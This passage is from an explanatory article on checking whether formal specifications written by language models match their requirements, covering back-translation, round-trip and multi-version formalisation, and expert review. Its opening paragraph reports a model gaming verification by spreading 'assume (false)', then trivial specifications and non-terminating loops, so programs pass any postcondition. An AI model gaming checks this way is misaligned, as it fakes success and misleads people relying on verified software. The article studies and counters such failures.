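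Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the system without the filters on 100 programs. At first only one translation contained "assume (false)". The system then used that translation as an example, and soon every translation contained the command. When the researchers blocked it, the model began producing trivial specifications and using a rare setting that permits infinite loops. A program that never finishes never returns a wrong answer, so it can satisfy almost any postcondition.

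The exploit step catches specifications that are obviously too weak. Like the mutation checks, it misses a specification that precisely describes the wrong behavior. It may also reject a good specification when the correct program is trivial, such as one that clears a list by returning an empty list. A person still has to compare the specification with the requirement.

### Back-translation

The obvious way to make that comparison is to give a model both texts and ask whether they match, but the requirement then biases how the model reads the specification. A model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to find a specification of sorting and may miss that a clause is absent, much as people in the reading experiments supplied an "always" that wasn't there.

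claimcheck, the tool that Amster and colleagues built, uses *back-translation*, which means turning a formal specification back into ordinary language. It splits the work between two models:

1. The translator receives only the formal specification and describes in plain English what it guarantees.
2. The judge receives this description and the original requirement, and decides whether they express the same guarantee.

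One requirement in their collection is to remove the front element from an array *a* and return the result *c*. The Dafny contract reads:

ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]

In Dafny, a[i..j] includes position i but stops just before position j, so this slice drops the last element. The correct slice would be a[1..]. The translator wrote that *c* contains "all elements except the last one", and the judge reported that the requirement was to remove the first. The mistake is hard to spot in the code because the contract looks much like the correct one. A translator that already knew the requirement might easily have written "removes the front element".

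To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. Of these, 362 cover textbook programs in Dafny, and the rest cover mathematics competition problems in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. They made most of the incorrect pairs by introducing errors into correct ones, for instance by changing a number or negating a theorem. A judge could do well just by noticing which statements look edited, so the researchers added 1,029 correct pairs whose formal side they had rewritten without changing its meaning, for example by inserting a double negation.

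An early version had a smaller leak because claimcheck's prompts included each pair's name, and names such as "abs__C1" revealed how the pair was made. The researchers removed the names and replaced all the earlier figures.

Each score below is the average of the percentage of right pairs that the judge accepts and the percentage of wrong pairs that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything would score 50. The "list" is a set of harmless rewrites and common errors to look for. Claimcheck's judge also receives this list.

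| Method | Judge | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call with both texts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| One call with both texts and the list | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, with the formal text also given to the judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
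| One call with both texts and the list | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.6 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| claimcheck, with the formal text also given to the judge | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.2 | 96.1 | 92.8 | 95.3 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the plain single call and 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the single call with the list. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck rejected only 88.4 percent of the wrong statements, while the single call with the list rejected 95.9 percent, so claimcheck accepted almost three times as many wrong statements. A team that mainly wants to catch wrong specifications would have preferred the single call with the list in Lean.

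Amster and colleagues also changed one part of the tool at a time. When they gave the translator the requirement, the average score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the share of wrong pairs rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. This is good evidence that the translator should not see the requirement, since its descriptions drifted towards what the requirement asked for. Skipping the back-translation lowered the average score by 2.8 to 6.0 points. Giving the judge the formal text as well lowered it by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mainly because the judge then disputed more correct specifications.

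The gain nearly disappeared with the strongest judge tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash. A single call to this model with the list scored between 92 and 96, and claimcheck came within a point of the single call's score in every language. With a weaker judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, claimcheck scored 18.6 to 25.2 points higher than the plain single call. Back-translation seems to help better models less because they are less easily led by the requirement. The collection may also be too easy to show a difference between high-scoring methods. All the tests with other judges used the version of claimcheck that also passes on the formal text, which did worse with Claude Sonnet, so the comparison is not quite complete.

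Amster and colleagues also cite evidence against back-translation, from an earlier study of Lean statements that models had written and people then labelled. Back-translation scored 0.65 and direct comparison 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The study used an older model throughout, but errors that models make on their own may still be harder to catch by back-translation than errors that researchers plant.

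### A thousand specifications

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, claimcheck rejected 94.5 percent of the wrong contracts and accepted 91.7 percent of the right ones. If language models had written 1,000 Dafny specifications and 100 were wrong, claimcheck would at those rates flag 94.5 wrong specifications and 900 × 0.083 = 74.7 right ones, leaving a team about 169 to read. It would accept the other five or six wrong ones.

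| Method | Flagged | Wrong ones among the flagged | Wrong ones that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One call with both texts | 268 | 88 | 12 |
| One call with both texts and the list | 222 | 92 | 8 |
| claimcheck | 169 | 94 or 95 | 5 or 6 |

People then review 169 specifications instead of 1,000, and more than half of the warnings are correct. About 0.7 percent of the 831 specifications that pass are wrong, compared with 10 percent of the original 1,000.

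The warnings become less useful as the specifications improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, claimcheck flags nine or ten of them and 82 correct ones, so roughly one warning in ten is real. Reviewers who find nine false alarms in a row may stop reading carefully. The rates come from 62 short textbook programs with planted errors, so a team should plant a few errors in its own specifications and measure the rates there before relying on these figures.

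Each warning comes with two English texts and a stated discrepancy. A pharmacist can compare "at most 2 mg per hour" with "at most 2 mg per dose" without reading any logic, so back-translation may be useful even where a strong judge doesn't need it. But nobody in this study tested it with domain experts, and in the capture-the-flag experiment an English version of the formula did not make people more accurate. A model also writes the description and can leave out the clause that matters, so a formal-methods engineer should check it against the formula before the expert relies on it.

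### Formalising the requirement twice

Instead of relying on a judge's opinion, other methods produce two or more formal versions of a requirement and use a solver to check whether they are equivalent. The solver's answer is reliable, but it doesn't establish whether any version matches the requirement.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies a round-trip check to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model formalised each rule, translated the formula back into English, and formalised that English again. If the two formulas were not equivalent, a model predicted which step had gone wrong and redid it. Before repair, the two formulas were equivalent for between 45 and 67 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.

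This method's weakness is that it doesn't use the original rule after the first step. For example, a rule might require drivers to stop for a school bus unless it is on the other side of a divided highway. If the first formula leaves out the exception, and the English description and second formula follow it faithfully, the solver correctly reports that the two formulas are equivalent. The formulas always match when the second and third steps preserve meaning, however bad the first formula is. claimcheck might catch this error because its judge compares the description with the original rule.

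The round trip is still somewhat informative, because a rule that is hard to translate in one direction tends to be hard in the other. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to estimate whether each description had drifted from the original rule. The model flagged drift for about 16 percent of the rules whose formulas matched and 29 percent of the others. These percentages are rough because the model is error-prone. The repairs are also designed only to make the formulas match, so a higher rate of agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the formulas became more faithful.

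In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) describe VERIMED, which has a model formalise each requirement several times, starting from the original sentence each time. They used it on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, formalising each one five times with settings that encourage variety. For 12 requirements, the solver found that the versions were not all equivalent. Two of these set limits for detecting air in the blood line, one for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min". The versions disagreed at exactly 200. If both ranges exclude that value, no limit applies, and if both include it, the machine has to obey two limits at once. Someone could easily set the flow rate to exactly 200, because it is a round number.

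The tool then had the model rewrite each ambiguous sentence until all five versions matched, which worked for all 12. The rewritten sentences are clear, at least to that model, but the model chose which reading to keep. VERIMED shows the new wording to the user, and someone who knows dialysis machines should look at the disputed value itself, as with the distinguishing traces described earlier.

VERIMED's other checks found a problem that needs the same kind of reviewer. One requirement says that if the pressure in the vein line falls below its lower limit during start-up, the software must stop the blood pump and raise an alarm. Another says that the pressure "is always at least 22.5 mmHg" above that limit. Read as logic, the two requirements imply that the pressure never falls below the limit, so the alarm is never triggered. The second requirement might be a fact about the machine, a goal,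 or an instruction for where to set the limit. If it is a goal, the alarm covers the times when the machine misses it. A verifier that takes it as a fact would accept a machine with no such alarm.

### When the versions share a mistake

Versions of a specification can agree because they all omit the same thing. One of VERIMED's requirements is that the blood pump stops and remains stopped, but its formulas describe a single moment and cannot express "remains". Five versions would all leave it out, and the solver would find them equivalent. They would also agree if the original sentence omitted a condition that every nurse takes for granted.

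A model may also produce a particular misreading more often than the correct reading. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an exercise to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. In 30 attempts, a model wrote the correct specification five times, and eight times it wrote one that also allows −1 when such a position exists. Taking the most common version would therefore select the wrong one. Two attempts picked at random would both be correct with probability (5/30)², or 2.8 percent, and would both make this mistake with probability (8/30)², or 7.1 percent.

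More generally, suppose a model formalises a certain requirement correctly with probability *p*, and two wrong versions match with probability *c*. If the attempts are independent, the share of matching pairs that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)²*c* / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²*c*)

Dai and colleagues measured *c* at about 25 percent on a set of fairly easy exercises. At that value, 1.5 percent of matching pairs are wrong when *p* is 0.8, but 36 percent are wrong when *p* is 0.4. Agreement is therefore least informative for difficult requirements, where reviewers most need help.

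To address this, they make the model express the same idea in two ways. The system splits a batch of sampled formulas into reusable pieces twice, cutting them differently each time. This produces two small languages, and the same formula is structured differently in each. They call these *contrapuntal languages*, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. The model formalises the requirement in both languages, and the system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two results equivalent.

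A specification counted as correct if it allowed the known right outputs and rejected the outputs of every buggy program tried. Averaged over three model settings, accepted specifications were correct more often than under the best alternative, by a relative 12.0 percent on the easier collection and 42.9 percent on the harder one. Still, only 50 to 81 percent of them were correct, depending on the collection and the model. The models were small, and larger ones would probably do better.

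The method also accepted a specification for only 30 percent of the easier tasks and 9 percent of the harder ones, whereas picking the most common version produced an answer for 73 and 49 percent. Accepting so few is reasonable when, for most tasks, none of the sampled formulas was right. But the two languages share their building blocks, so if every sampled formula contains the same misunderstanding, it appears in both languages. On the easier tasks, the chance that two wrong versions match fell only from 25 to 22 percent.

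Two versions of a specification can be proved equivalent and still both be wrong, as the expert who read 300 Lean specifications for Wang and colleagues found in nine cases. Disagreement between versions is more useful to a reviewer because it always points to something that needs a decision. Dai and colleagues found an exercise that asks whether any rotation of one word occurs in another, but doesn't say what the answer should be if the word being rotated is empty. Eight of ten formulas in one language required "no" for this case, and all ten in the other required "yes", so a reviewer who saw only one language might have thought the matter was settled.

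### What is left to read in a famous theorem

In 2026 Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The checker verifies the steps of such a proof, but a person still needs to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms it depends on, because a model could have proved something easier than the intended theorem.

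Reviewing the statement of Fermat's theorem takes little time. The statement is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. If someone left out "positive", the statement would be false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and the proof would fail. An error that made the statement too narrow would be more dangerous. If the statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would be true and far easier to prove. Fermat himself found an argument for that case in the seventeenth century.

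The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. Under the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptional groups, and each of these needs a definition. If one definition were so loose that every finite simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial. Finding such a mistake requires knowledge of group theory. Mathematicians agree on what the theorem should state, but most software projects can't count on similar agreement about their specifications.

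### Experts who correct the rules

In many organisations, the requirements exist only as policy documents. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service, test a chatbot's answers against such documents. A company uploads its policy, and language models turn it into variables and logical rules. Someone who knows the policy then reviews them and tries them on questions and scenarios with known answers.

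An invented example shows what such a reviewer might find. A policy says that full-time employees with more than a year of service may take parental leave. The software produces this rule:

*full_time* ∧ *months* ≥ 12 → *may_take_leave*

In one test scenario, a full-time employee has exactly 12 months of service. The rule grants leave, but a personnel officer knows that "more than a year" excludes this person. In another, a part-time employee takes leave. The rule allows it because it doesn't mention part-time staff, and the officer has to say whether the policy was meant to exclude them. The officer can judge both cases without knowing what the arrow in the rule means, and might not have thought of either when reading the rule.

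VERIMED has a similar function, which Hall and Eiers tested on 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. Without feedback, 55.4 percent of the model's answers followed from the formal rules. When the solver returned the violated requirements and a counterexample after each failed answer, the figure rose to 98.5 percent. Hall and Eiers counted an answer as correct if it followed from the rules, so a wrong answer can pass if a rule is wrong, and users may trust it more because it passed a solver's check. Reviewing the rules is therefore more important than reviewing individual answers.

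### Experts and non-experts

The Dagstuhl participants disagreed on how far to trust models with this work. Chechik and colleagues report that the working group on language models strongly rejected using them for verification. The group wanted models to generate and explain specifications, and people to choose among the results. A different group listed using models as judges among the promising approaches for tasks that have no conventional way to check an answer. The claimcheck results support a position in between. A judge that misses five or six wrong specifications in a hundred is accurate enough to prioritize specifications for human review, but not to certify the rest.

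Three participants, Pamela Zave, Alcino Cunha and Eunsuk Kang, discussed using language models to describe the world around a system. They advised against it for non-experts but thought it was a good idea for experts. A model can help an expert get started, write down the description in ordinary or formal language, and answer questions meant to test it. They also wanted methods that encourage experts to keep thinking for themselves. These are their opinions, and they didn't present an experiment.

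Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed described preliminary results that support the same conclusion. He gave people and AI agents the same task, designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents, but they often settled on details too early, and the meaning of their terms shifted as they worked. He called these documents "specifictions". The people drew on unwritten knowledge and reworded the problem several times before formalizing anything.

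The assumption that a nurse reaches the infusion pump within two minutes of an alarm shows why a reviewer's expertise matters. A model asked how this assumption could fail might suggest a fire drill, two alarms at once, or a nurse who can't hear the alarm through a closed door. A programmer would have to guess which of these are likely, but the head nurse knows that the ward's doors stay open and that two alarms go off at once every night.
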